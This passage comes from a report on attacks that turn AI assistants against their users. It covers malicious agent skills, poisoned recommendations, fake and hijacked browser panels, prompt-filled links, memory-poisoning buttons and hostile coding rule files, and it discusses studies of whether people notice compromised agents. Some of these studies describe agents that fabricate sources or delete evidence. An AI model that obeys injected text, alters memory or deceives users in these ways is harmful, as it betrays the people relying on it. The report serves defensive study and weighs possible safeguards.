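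Criminals published these skills, so the attack was in actual use. But Trend Micro observed the agent's behaviour in its own tests, and it does not say how many victims there were. It found 39 such skills, since taken down, on OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, and more than 2,200 malicious skills on GitHub. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Koi Security's count of 341 malicious skills and Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks carried malicious payloads. The counts overlap, and none measures how often people installed the skills.

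Encouragingly, the same skill failed against the better of the two models. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better still. But the user chooses which model runs the agent, and someone who picks a cheap one may not realize that it's also easier to fool.

### Poisoned recommendations

An attacker doesn't need to give the assistant instructions if it will repeat what it finds on the web. On 26 May, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that used fake download sites for free PC utilities, such as CrystalDiskInfo, HWMonitor and FurMark. People who use these tools often own powerful graphics cards, which the attackers wanted for mining cryptocurrency.

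The download included the real utility, so it would have worked as expected. A malicious file beside it installed a remote-access tool, which the attackers used to add the mining software. The software stopped mining when the graphics card was busy, so the owner was less likely to notice a slow computer. Microsoft warns that attackers could later use the same access to steal data or deploy ransomware.

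Microsoft linked more than 150 malicious domains to the campaign, but the evidence that chatbots sent people to those sites is weaker. Microsoft saw reports in April that chatbots had given out the links when people asked where to download software. VirusTotal's traffic data also suggested that some visitors may have come from chatbot conversations. Microsoft says only that users "may have been directed" this way, and doesn't estimate how many. Manipulated search results also led people to the sites, so chatbots may have accounted for a small share of the victims.

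The evidence of harm is firmer for fake phone numbers. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) describes victims who lost money after calling numbers in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows with its search results. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) shows that the problem continued in March 2026. These cases resemble the fake call centres in the Globes report.

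In December 2025 the security company Aurascape found that AI assistants were giving out fake airline phone numbers because attackers had planted them across the web, including on hacked government and university sites, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews. Aurascape called this the first real campaign of its kind that it knew of. The assistants found the same number in several places, some of them reputable, and repeated it. The attack used no hidden instructions, and a person searching by hand could have made the same mistake.

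AI search engines and ordinary ones seem to share much of this problem. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) examined 125,555 domains that both kinds of engine returned and found that 439, or about one in 286, were labelled malicious. Some came up for harmless topics. The study also compared the malicious domains that pairs of engines returned for the same query. For 85% of the pairs, on average, more than half of the malicious domains that either engine returned appeared in both engines' results. So removing a malicious site from the web, or sharing a warning about it, would protect users of many engines.

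The count probably misses some sites, since a new site can do harm before anyone labels it. It also doesn't reflect how the engines present results. A search page usually shows the fake site next to the real one, while a chatbot may give a single link.

### Fake and hijacked panels

Many browsers now have an assistant in a panel beside the web page. A browser extension, an add-on that can change what the browser displays, may be able to imitate that panel. SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* demonstrates this on Comet, an AI browser, and SquareX says the attack is also possible in Brave, Edge and Firefox. The company sells protection against malicious extensions, so it has an interest in the result.

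The fake panel uses a real language model, and SecurityWeek reports that it answers most questions normally. It changes an answer only when the user asks for certain kinds of instructions. A suspicious user who tested it with a few everyday questions would therefore find nothing wrong.

In one demonstration, the user asked how to install a popular Mac tool. The panel gave the correct steps with one command replaced, and the new command let the attacker control the computer. This is close to ClickFix, except that the instructions appear to come from the user's own assistant. In another demonstration, a user wanted to sell cryptocurrency, and the panel sent them to a fake login page. In another, it recommended a file-sharing site that gained access to the user's Gmail and Google Drive. SquareX's founder, Vivek Ramachandran, said people "blindly follow AI-generated instructions" (SiliconANGLE,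 2025), but the demonstrations didn't measure how many do.

In another demonstration, Unit 42 used a flaw in Chrome to take over the real Gemini panel. The flaw let an extension with basic permissions insert its own code into the panel. The extension could then show a phishing page there, take screenshots, read local files or turn on the camera. The user only had to open Gemini. Even an expert could not have detected the attack by checking whether the panel was genuine, because it was. Unit 42 reported the flaw in October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026.

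Both attacks require the victim to install a malicious extension first. Criminals have overcome this obstacle many times. Kahllon's *AiFrame* describes 30 Chrome extensions that posed as AI assistants and reached more than 260,000 users. Google's Chrome Web Store had marked several of them as "Featured". After the store removed one, an identical copy appeared under a new name within about two weeks.

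These extensions were used in real attacks, although Kahllon reports only that they collected information, not that they gave false answers. They could send the text of any page the user was viewing to the operators, and 15 of them could read Gmail messages. Their panels loaded from the operators' server, so the operators could change what users saw at any time without submitting an update to the store. They could use this to start giving false answers to people who had used the extension safely for months.

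DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* describes related extensions that already insert the attackers' content into every web page and demand payment for free services. Microsoft separately found extensions that collected people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, with activity in more than 20,000 organisations' accounts. Criminals can clearly get fake assistants into many browsers. Using one to give selective false advice, as SquareX did, would be a fairly small further step.

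### What the assistant adds to the deception

Li and colleagues point out that a compromised agent's message can fit the person's work. In the OpenClaw attack, the request to install something appeared during a task the user had just assigned. In the Copilot test, the assistant followed instructions in the attacker's text to look up the user's recent messages. Permiso points out that an attacker could use details from such messages to make a false alert more convincing, without knowing them beforehand.

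The assistant also makes the attacker's message look more credible, even when it doesn't change a word. In the Gemini demonstration, it copied the attacker's warning exactly and put it at the end of a neat, otherwise accurate summary. A reader who checked the first few sentences against the email would find that they matched, and might reasonably trust the rest.

As with the vendor email, the summary leaves out the sender's address, so a false warning can seem to come from Google. A chatbot's download link similarly appears without the other search results, which might have included the official site. Permiso calls this "trust transfer" because people extend their trust in the assistant to words that an outsider wrote. These demonstrations weren't designed to measure how often people notice the deception anyway, which would require experiments with users.

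### Would source links and labels help?

Many assistants link to their sources. These links are useful when the assistant has misread a good source, but much less useful when the source itself is bad. Someone who followed a link to check one of the airline numbers might have found the same false number on a university website. In the Gemini case, a link to the email would have shown a message with no visible warning. A suspicious reader could take that as a sign of fraud, but another might conclude that Google had added the warning.

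A provenance label, which shows where a piece of text came from, addresses that confusion. Figueroa suggests that assistants visually separate their own words from quoted material and let users ask why a particular line is there. Labeled "text from this email", the false password warning would have been much harder to mistake for a message from Google.

The application would have to add the label itself, based on its own record of what the model had read. A model that follows an attacker's instructions to write a false alert may also follow instructions to label it as official. Summaries are harder to label, because nearly every sentence in one comes from the email or page. A label on the whole summary would be accurate, but people would see it every day and might stop reading it. Labels only on links, phone numbers and account warnings would probably work better, though none of these researchers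 tested either kind on users.

Applications could also give outside text fewer privileges. ChatGPT made the links on Permiso's test page clickable and loaded the page's images automatically. If it had shown full web addresses as plain text and no images, the false notice would still have appeared, but without the QR code or a clickable link. This would make summaries less convenient when the links are genuine.

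Labels can't help when the panel is fake, and a familiar logo or layout is no evidence that the assistant is real, because whoever draws the panel can draw those too. Employers can reduce this risk by controlling which extensions staff may install, and Kahllon recommends auditing the ones already in use.

### Can software filter out the false answers?

One defense is to remove hidden text from an email before the assistant reads it. This would have stopped the Gemini demonstration, and readers lose nothing because they couldn't see the text anyway. But it would not have stopped the calendar attack, which used an invitation title that anyone could read, or the OpenClaw skills, which stated their false requirement openly.

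Figueroa also proposes checking the assistant's answer for phone numbers, links and urgent security language. But many legitimate emails contain all three, so a summary of a real message from a bank could set off the filter. If that happened often, people would want to turn it off. The filter could instead flag only phone numbers and links that don't appear in the visible part of the original email. This would catch those hidden in the email, with fewer false alarms.

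Nassi and colleagues suggest running a request both with and without the outside material and comparing the results. This works well for their Kickstarter example, because the reply to a thank-you shouldn't depend on what is in the calendar. It works less well for summaries, because a summary is supposed to change with the email, so a difference between the two results wouldn't show that anything was wrong.

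The assistant could check each link before recommending it. *When Search Goes Wrong* (2025) advises examining both the address and the content of the page, but warns that this may slow down answers. *MalURLBench* (2026) gave 12 popular language models malicious links with disguised addresses, and the attacks often succeeded, so a model's own assessment of a link isn't a reliable safeguard.

Letting the model search the web helps somewhat. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) tested whether models would write code containing the addresses of scam sites. Without a web search, 50.04% of the results on its test prompts were malicious. When the models could first search for evidence about the addresses, the rate fell by about two-fifths, to 29.41%. In some of the remaining cases the search found no clear warning about the site, and in others the model found evidence but failed to act on it.

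These rates come from a test of scam addresses and don't show how often assistants recommend such sites in everyday use. The failures still matter in campaigns like the one Microsoft described, where the attackers kept many domains in use. A new site may have no bad reputation to find. Until link checks improve, people can ask an assistant which program to download, then get the address from somewhere else, such as the documentation for a copy they already have or their employer's list of approved software.

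## How are people led to bring hostile instructions into their own assistant?

Users can also give their assistant the attacker's instructions themselves, for example by pasting in a prompt somebody recommended or clicking a link that opens the assistant with a question already typed. The assistant then receives those instructions as a message from its own user.

*Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on indirect prompt injection, called attacks that lead people to give their own assistant hostile instructions "user-driven injections". It mentions an exploit in which a website hid a malicious prompt in text that visitors copied and then pasted into ChatGPT. This resembles pasting a command into a terminal, except that the text is in ordinary language and the assistant carries it out. Assistants have since gained memories, add-ons and access to people's email, so a hostile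 message can do more.

### Why assistants trust the user's message

AI developers try to limit injection by ranking the sources of text. OpenAI says its models can receive instructions from the company, developers who build on the models, and users, and should follow the higher authority when instructions conflict. Outside material ranks lowest. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version of these rules, models ignore instructions in untrusted data by default.

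The ranking makes sense, since the assistant should take orders from the user and not from a stranger's email. But it depends on the software identifying where each piece of text came from. When a user pastes in an attacker's prompt, it gets the user's rank instead of the lowest one, so a model can follow the ranking perfectly and still do what the attacker wants.

Other defences make the same assumption. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes a rule that lets Claude open only web addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned. The rule is meant to stop a hostile page from getting Claude to leak private data by putting it into a new address and opening that address. An address inside a pasted prompt would presumably count as one the user entered. Claude still couldn't add private data to it, but it could open the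 attacker's page and read more instructions there.

### Prompts that people paste in

People share prompts on social media and sell them in online marketplaces. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a job applicant who finds a hostile prompt that is supposed to polish cover letters. It looks like gibberish, with scraps of several languages. She pastes it in with her letter, gets an empty reply and assumes that it didn't work. But the assistant has picked out her personal details and sent them to the attacker by loading an invisible image.

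A program produced the gibberish by searching for text that would control the model without revealing its purpose to a reader. The search needed models whose internal workings are public, but the resulting prompts also worked on commercial assistants built on similar models. On Mistral's Le Chat, the prompt triggered the leak every time, and about 80% of the details it sent were correct. That figure doesn't account for details it missed. The attack also worked on the chatbot ChatGLM.

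Willison (2024) reports in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* that Mistral fixed the leak by restricting images. That blocked one way for data to leak, but people can still paste in prompts they don't understand. Fu and colleagues tested assistants rather than people, so we don't know how many people would use a prompt like this. Most would probably hesitate unless someone had told them that the odd wording made it work. A malicious sentence in two pages of useful advice might be easier to miss.

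People can also bring in hostile instructions by uploading files. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) describes tests in which short, plain instructions in ordinary-looking documents changed what public chat services told users who uploaded those documents. Some instructions made the assistant drop the task, and others replaced or slanted its answer.

Uploaded files should be easier to handle than pasted text because the software can identify which words came from a file. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a 2024 rule that models must treat instructions in attachments and quoted text as information. But pasted text often has no quotation marks, so the model may be unable to tell where the user's own words end.

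### Links that open the assistant with a question filled in

Many assistants accept links that contain a prewritten message. Clicking one opens the assistant in the person's own account, with the message already in the text box. In some products the message was also sent automatically, so the click was enough to start the attack.

ChatGPT used to work this way. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), the security company Tenable reported the problem in April 2025. OpenAI released a fix to everyone by the end of that month, but Tenable found in May that the problem was still there. In July, OpenAI said it had added protections that use the browser's report of whether a visit came from another website. That report is good evidence because the text in the link can't change it.

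The security company Varonis found three such flaws in Microsoft's Copilot and disclosed them in 2026. The first, Reprompt, could keep taking data after the user had closed Copilot, SecurityWeek reports. It didn't affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*. A similar flaw later in the year, SearchLeak, did affect them. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that it could extract emails, calendar entries and files. Microsoft gave SearchLeak a maximum severity rating of critical, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

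Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) traces the third flaw to a faulty assumption in Copilot's design. Copilot can read a person's Gmail or Google Drive if they have connected those accounts, and it treated every request to read them as one the user had started. Microsoft took about eight months to release the patches. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used CoSnitch in a real attack.

Varonis found the same weakness in Rovo, a workplace assistant from the software company Atlassian. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* notes that nothing showed the session had started from an outside link. Underhill (2026) reports in *DEF CON 34* that Atlassian has since addressed the flaw.

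Two flaws in Anthropic's products differed in whether the user had to send the hostile instructions themselves. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes a flaw in which the user had to press Enter after clicking a link, but the message box could contain instructions they couldn't see. Oasis Security, where Luz works, also found that attackers could bring people to the link with a Google ad showing a real claude.com address. *PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026) describes a later flaw in the Claude Desktop app that required nothing from the user after the click. Depending on the setup, an attacker could copy private conversations or run code on the computer.

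| Flaw | Product | What the person had to do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable's finding | ChatGPT | Click | Further protections reported in July 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot, personal version | Click | In place by 14 January 2026 |
| Claudy Day | Claude.ai | Click, then press Enter | Hidden-text flaw fixed by March 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Click | Fixed in 2026 |
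| PromptFiction | Claude Desktop | Click | Fixed by July 2026 |
| RovoBlast | Atlassian Rovo | Click | Addressed by August 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot, personal version | Click | 18 August 2026 |

Security researchers found all seven. The table shows that several companies made much the same mistake, but not how many people criminals have attacked this way.

### Buttons that change the assistant's memory

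Ordinary businesses are already using these links. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that sent the assistant a request for a summary along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, so one click could affect answers weeks later.

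Microsoft examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses promoting themselves, including one that sold security products. The makers of free tools for creating the buttons advertised the tools as a way to get into an assistant's memory.

These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked or how many memories changed. It notes that success varied between assistants and over time. It has added protections to Copilot, and in several cases could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

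Some of the prompts promoted health and financial sites, where a biased recommendation may matter more than one for event-planning software. Microsoft also points out that a respectable site may have a comments section. An assistant that has learned to trust the whole site may give too much weight to a stranger's comment there.

Criminals could plant more harmful notes in an assistant's memory. As part of CoSnitch, Varonis used a web page to write to Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary, and in one test made Copilot say that a known software flaw posed no risk. The user has to find such a note in the settings and delete it, because changing the account's password doesn't remove it.

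### A worked example: who is speaking?

Suppose Priya, an office manager, reads a blog post by a company that sells accounting software. She clicks the summary button, and her assistant opens and summarizes the post. The button's link also contains a request to remember the company as the best supplier. A month later, she asks the assistant which accounting software to buy.

| Step | Whose words they appear to be | Whose words they are |
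|---|---|---|
| The browser opens the link | The company's | The company's |
| The assistant's website puts the text in the message box and sends it | Priya's | The company's |
| The model reads the message | Priya's | The company's |
| The memory stores a preference | Priya's | The company's |
| The model reads that preference a month later | Priya's | The company's |
| Priya reads the recommendation | The assistant's | Partly the company's |

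The mistake happens in the second row, when the website turns text from a link into a message from Priya. Everything after that works as designed. A better model wouldn't necessarily detect the mistake, because Priya could reasonably have asked it to remember a supplier she liked. The website had the information needed to prevent the mistake, but it didn't pass on the fact that the text came from a link.

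If Priya had to press send, the second row would be partly true, because she would have sent the message even though she hadn't written it. The label "user" covers both who wrote the words and who agreed to them. Priya agreed to a summary, but she agreed to the memory change only if she saw that part and understood it.

### Projects and add-ons accepted through one question

Programmers often work on projects that other people started, and they download rule files and skills to guide their coding agents. An agent may ask once, at the start, whether the programmer trusts the project as a whole, but a hostile instruction may be a single line in one file. Files can also change after the programmer answers, which complicates any later dispute over who was responsible.

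*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested what happens when a programmer imports a hostile rule file. The researchers gave two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, ordinary tasks in five real codebases and recorded which commands the agents ran. Across 314 hostile instructions, the attacks succeeded 41% to 84% of the time. The tools used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

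The hostile text is hard to filter because it can look like a routine project requirement. Blocking the agent from running commands doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent can still write harmful code that the programmer later runs. Liu and colleagues also list flaws in Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other tools that let attackers bypass safeguards such as the trust question. They link several of the Cursor flaws to older versions.

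Skills are another source of untrusted instructions. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk, which found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware. Publishing a skill required little more than a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

Showing users who made an add-on helps. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* says that ChatGPT apps with their own on-screen controls must clearly name their developer, and warns that misleading controls could encourage unsafe actions. A name makes it harder for an app to pass as ChatGPT, though a user may know nothing about the developer. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping the agent away from sensitive files when a programmer opens an unfamiliar project, which limits the damage if the programmer wrongly trusts it.

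### What would help, and what it would cost

The least burdensome remedy is to make people press send. Anthropic chose it for PromptFiction, so text from a link now stays in the box until the user sends it. This adds one click for honest users and stops a link from acting by itself. But someone who has just clicked a summary button wants the summary, and may press send without reading the rest of the prompt. None of these reports measured how often people read prompts filled in by links.

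People can't read instructions that the software doesn't show them. Claudy Day used invisible text, and PromptFiction could put its instructions out of view below a harmless opening. An assistant should display everything it will send to the model, and could alert users when a link has supplied more text than fits in the box. These measures would barely inconvenience users. They wouldn't have helped much against the Imprompter prompt, which was fully visible but meaningless to a human reader, although software could warn people about unreadable text.

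Memory changes should be visible when they happen. A short notice showing what the assistant had saved, and that the request came from a link, would have given Priya a chance to undo it. Copilot already lets people view and delete saved memories, but the list is several menus deep, and Varonis says many users don't know it exists. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to justify a suspicious recommendation. Any references it gives could be useful, but its explanation may draw on the same planted note. Frequent notices would be a nuisance, so it may be better to require confirmation only when the request came from an outside source.

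Marking outside text as untrusted comes closest to addressing the cause. This is fairly easy when the text comes from a link, because the software can identify the words the link supplied. OpenAI's Model Spec also lets developers mark text as untrusted. In *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*, a developer reports trying this in a program that writes meeting minutes. As the developer wanted, the model refused to follow instructions in the marked text.

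Refusing to follow instructions in pasted text could make the assistant much less useful. People often paste a colleague's prompt, a client's style guide or an editor's list of corrections because they want the assistant to follow it. If the assistant treated all of this only as information, users would have to tell it each time to follow the text, and they would probably start doing so by habit, even when the text was an attacker's prompt.

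A compromise would be to let pasted text shape the answer but not change the assistant's memory, read private files or contact an outside website. The colleague's prompt would still work for rewriting a letter, and the hostile one could at worst produce a bad letter. People whose pasted instructions legitimately need more access, such as a manager's list of files to update, would have to approve it, and the protection would then depend on whether they understood what they were approving.

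## Do people notice when their assistant is deceiving them?

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 303 people worked with compromised agents. Few sensed a problem, and even fewer could say what it was.

The study's figures are less reliable than they look because the paper contradicts itself on basic matters, such as how many people saw each kind of warning. But other experiments, in which researchers made an AI give wrong answers and observed what people did, mostly support the same conclusion.

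### How the experiment worked

Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a test platform with nine everyday and professional scenarios, each containing an attack. Each scenario had its own agent and realistic materials, such as CVs, a working email account or the code of a real program. Participants received a role and a goal, such as choosing the best job candidate, and a tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the task.

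Five of the attacks used hidden text in something the agent read. In one, the text made a medical agent miscalculate a depression score, so a patient appeared to be at high risk. In another, a search agent switched off its own web search and made up its sources. Three scenarios involved the agent's memory. For example, a secretary agent arranged a health appointment and then mentioned the user's heart surgery in a flight booking. This looks more like a fault than an attack, since it needs no outsider. In the remaining scenario, a tampered description of one taxi service led a travel agent to add ten dollars to a rival's fare.

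Each person completed three scenarios in about 40 minutes and received one of three kinds of warning. Some saw a disclaimer at the start. Others saw a small icon and a reminder beside each of the agent's answers. The rest were interrupted by an alert when the agent produced something suspicious, and had to acknowledge it before continuing.

Participants filled in a questionnaire on whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in each task. Both "yes" and "unsure" counted as sensing a problem. Participants counted as having identified the attack only if they also correctly described how it worked.

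Participants sensed a problem in 8.6% of tasks with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the constant reminders and 25.0% with the alerts. They identified the attack in 2.7% of tasks with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alerts. So when participants sensed a problem, they correctly identified it less than a third of the time if they had seen only the disclaimer, but more than two-thirds of the time if they had seen alerts.

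This difference matters because someone who feels vaguely uneasy about a hiring recommendation may reread the CV, find nothing wrong and accept the recommendation, while someone who suspects hidden text in the CV knows to ignore the agent's ranking.

### Why people missed the attacks

Li and colleagues sort the participants' explanations into six patterns:

- They concentrated on the task and had no attention left for security.
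- They checked the first few results and trusted the rest.
- They had security concerns but set them aside because the agent was so useful.
- They took a warning as a sign of a well-made system.
- They assumed that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
- They became less careful as the agent kept succeeding.

The researchers think these patterns reinforce each other. People discover how useful the agent is, check it less, and eventually let it decide for them. That's plausible, but comments from a single 40-minute session can't show that it happens in this order.

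Most of the patterns are forms of automation bias, which psychologists first described in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, like an employee who pays the account named in a false summary. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, like a traveller who overlooks the medical details in a booking form the agent filled in.

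Psychologists attribute much of this to limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who argued that both complacency about automated advice and the failure to verify it come from how people divide their attention. Checking an agent competes for attention with the work the person is trying to do. That would fit another HAT-Lab result, in which only 24% of people in the disclaimer group noticed the disclaimer.

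But inattention can't explain every miss, because some of the attacks were well hidden. The mail agent sent personal details to the attacker, then deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply. Participants could catch the travel agent only if they knew the rival company's real fare from somewhere else.

Li and colleagues also report an "awareness-action gap", meaning that people know which tasks are risky but don't act more carefully. Participants rated the severity of the medical attack at 4.33 out of 5, yet sensed a problem in only 7.3% of those tasks. However, the sample questionnaire in the paper describes the attack before it asks how severe it is. If the other questionnaires did the same, the ratings show what people thought after learning about the attack, not what they knew while working.

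Participants who said they had little trust in the agent's work sensed a problem in 23.2% of tasks, against 7.0% for the others. The same caution applies here, because participants rated their trust after the task, and noticing a problem may have lowered it. Their confidence in their ability to spot AI errors is easier to interpret because it was measured before the experiment. Participants with high and low confidence sensed problems at nearly the same rate, between 8% and 9%.

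### When a warning makes people trust the agent more

Participants who missed an attack often said afterwards that they trusted AI agents more than before. This tendency was stronger among those who had seen the reminders or alerts. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have concluded that the system was protecting them.

In the group with alerts, people who missed the attack rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, while people who noticed one rated it 3.96. Li and colleagues take the high ratings in this group as evidence that users value a useful interruption, but the users whom the agent had deceived gave the higher ratings. A company that judged its alerts by customer satisfaction could easily keep a bad design.

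The alerts helped much more in some tasks than in others:

| Task | Sensed a problem with the disclaimer | Sensed a problem with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues explain this by how much effort checking takes. Someone who sees an alert can reread a letter or look up a citation fairly quickly, but comparing fares or working out whether an email is genuine is harder. Other research supports this explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

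The HAT-Lab figures are weak support by themselves. Only about 20 people with alerts did each task, so the 15% for email is about three people. The tasks also differ in other ways, since the mail agent destroyed the evidence and the cover-letter agent left an odd spelling on the page.

### Do the numbers hold up?

The methods section gives the sizes of the three warning groups as 101, 103 and 99, but the results tables give 183, 60 and 60. The paper reports that 14.1% of people sensed a problem overall, which fits the sizes in the results tables. The sizes in the methods section would have produced about 17.8%. The results tables therefore probably describe the data that the researchers analysed, but it isn't clear what happened to the even, random assignment described in the methods section. If people were not assigned at random, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they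 saw.

The percentages are also shares of tasks, although the abstract presents the 8.6% as a share of participants. In this group, 183 people did three tasks each, and the 8.6% is 47 of those 549 tasks. Another table shows that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, sensed a problem at least once.

Judging by the task counts, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the disclaimer and the alerts. The gap between the reminders and the alerts is only 36 against 45 tasks out of 180, which could easily be chance. So there is little evidence here that interrupting people makes them more suspicious than reminding them constantly.

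Some p-values also differ between the text and the tables. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance were involved, and researchers usually look for one below .05. For the link between people's self-reported vigilance and noticing an attack, the p-value is .045 in the text and .054 in the table. The link with initial trust is the safer finding because both of its reported p-values, .021 and .007, are below .05.

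A bigger problem is that every scenario contained an attack, so a participant who answered "unsure" every time would have had a perfect score for sensing problems. To measure how well people tell good output from bad, the study also needed tasks in which the agent worked properly, so that it could count false alarms. If people with alerts would also have answered "yes" or "unsure" in 20% of harmless tasks, their 25% would show hardly any ability to detect deception.

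This problem affects the identification rates less, because a person who is suspicious of everything will rarely describe the right attack. The rise in identification from 2.7% to 17.2% is therefore better evidence that alerts helped than the rise in general suspicion is. But an alert that explained what was suspicious would also have made the attack easier to describe, and in daily use the same alert would sometimes be wrong.

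The questionnaire may also have raised the rates, because a participant who read about the manipulation in one task had good reason to suspect the others.

#### Would people be more careful if it mattered?

The HAT-Lab participants were online workers earning €9 an hour, and nobody would lose money or a job over a bad hiring decision. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that stakes and expertise affect automation bias. Nine of the studies it reviewed found the bias, and five of those used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work.

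Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of money directly. They asked people about small visual details in films, let them decline to answer, and supplied advice from an AI whose answers were almost always wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, those without AI declined to answer 32% of the time, compared with 2% for those with access to it.

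The researchers then paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. People with access to AI asked for its advice less often, declined 8% of the time and got 16% of the questions right, up from 11%. People without AI got about 28% right with no money involved. The payments made people with AI somewhat more careful, but they would still have done better without the advice. Ten cents is a small loss, and people might be more careful when a large payment at work is at stake.

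HAT-Lab's agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and the attacks succeeded in 98.9% of the researchers' trial runs. Current models may resist more of these attacks. That would make deception rarer, but it wouldn't be much evidence of how well people spot it. A better model could also present a false recommendation more convincingly.

### Are experts easier to fool?

Li and colleagues report that people with advanced IT or coding expertise were less likely than other participants to notice a problem. With the disclaimer, experts sensed a problem in 6.8% of tasks and other participants in 9.6%. Experts also did slightly worse in the other two groups. When a coding agent recommended a malicious software package, no expert noticed anything, while 8.1% of the others did. The researchers call this the "Expert's Paradox". They think experts check the quality of an agent's work but assume the agent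 is honest.

The evidence for this is thin. The group sizes imply that experts in the disclaimer group sensed a problem in 14 of 207 tasks, and the others in 33 of 342. If the experts had noticed six more attacks, the gap would have disappeared, and the paper reports no statistical test of it. The 8.1% could be as few as three people out of 37. The comparison may also be unfair to the experts overall, because the researchers gave the coding and medical scenarios to people with relevant backgrounds.

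The difference by education is clearer. People with a master's degree or doctorate sensed a problem in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education. A degree can be in any subject, so this result is weak evidence about technical skill.

Other experiments found that skill helps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed a test, and sometimes it contained an error that the tests missed. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the errors that the tests missed, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%.

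*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a similar result with 27 radiologists who rated mammograms. When the supposed AI suggested a wrong rating, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did best, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The results may conflict less than they seem to. A good programmer can find a bug by reading the code, and a radiologist can look at the image again. Technical skill helps less when noticing the deception requires knowing that somebody planted a false guide among the agent's reference documents. This explanation is tentative because Dissanayake and colleagues studied only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

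### What people do when the AI is wrong

Most experiments on AI advice have no attacker, but they are still useful here because a planted wrong answer can look much like an ordinary mistake to the user.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong and let most of them consult an AI assistant. The assistant gave the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others, chosen at random. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

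Unlike HAT-Lab, this experiment can show whether people tell good advice from bad. They could to some extent, rejecting 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones. A group without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with access to the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The assistant's wrong answers were tempting ones that many people would have given anyway, so the drop of about 14 points from the group without AI measures the damage better than the 79.8% of wrong answers that people accepted.

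People with access to the assistant were also more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues also found misplaced confidence. In 79% of the tasks where programmers missed a silent error, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had dealt with the error, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 when they missed it.

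Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested something closer to deliberate deception. They instructed a language model to argue for a particular answer to each reasoning question, and some of those answers were false. Students discussed five questions with the model, and the researchers warned them that it might not always be correct.

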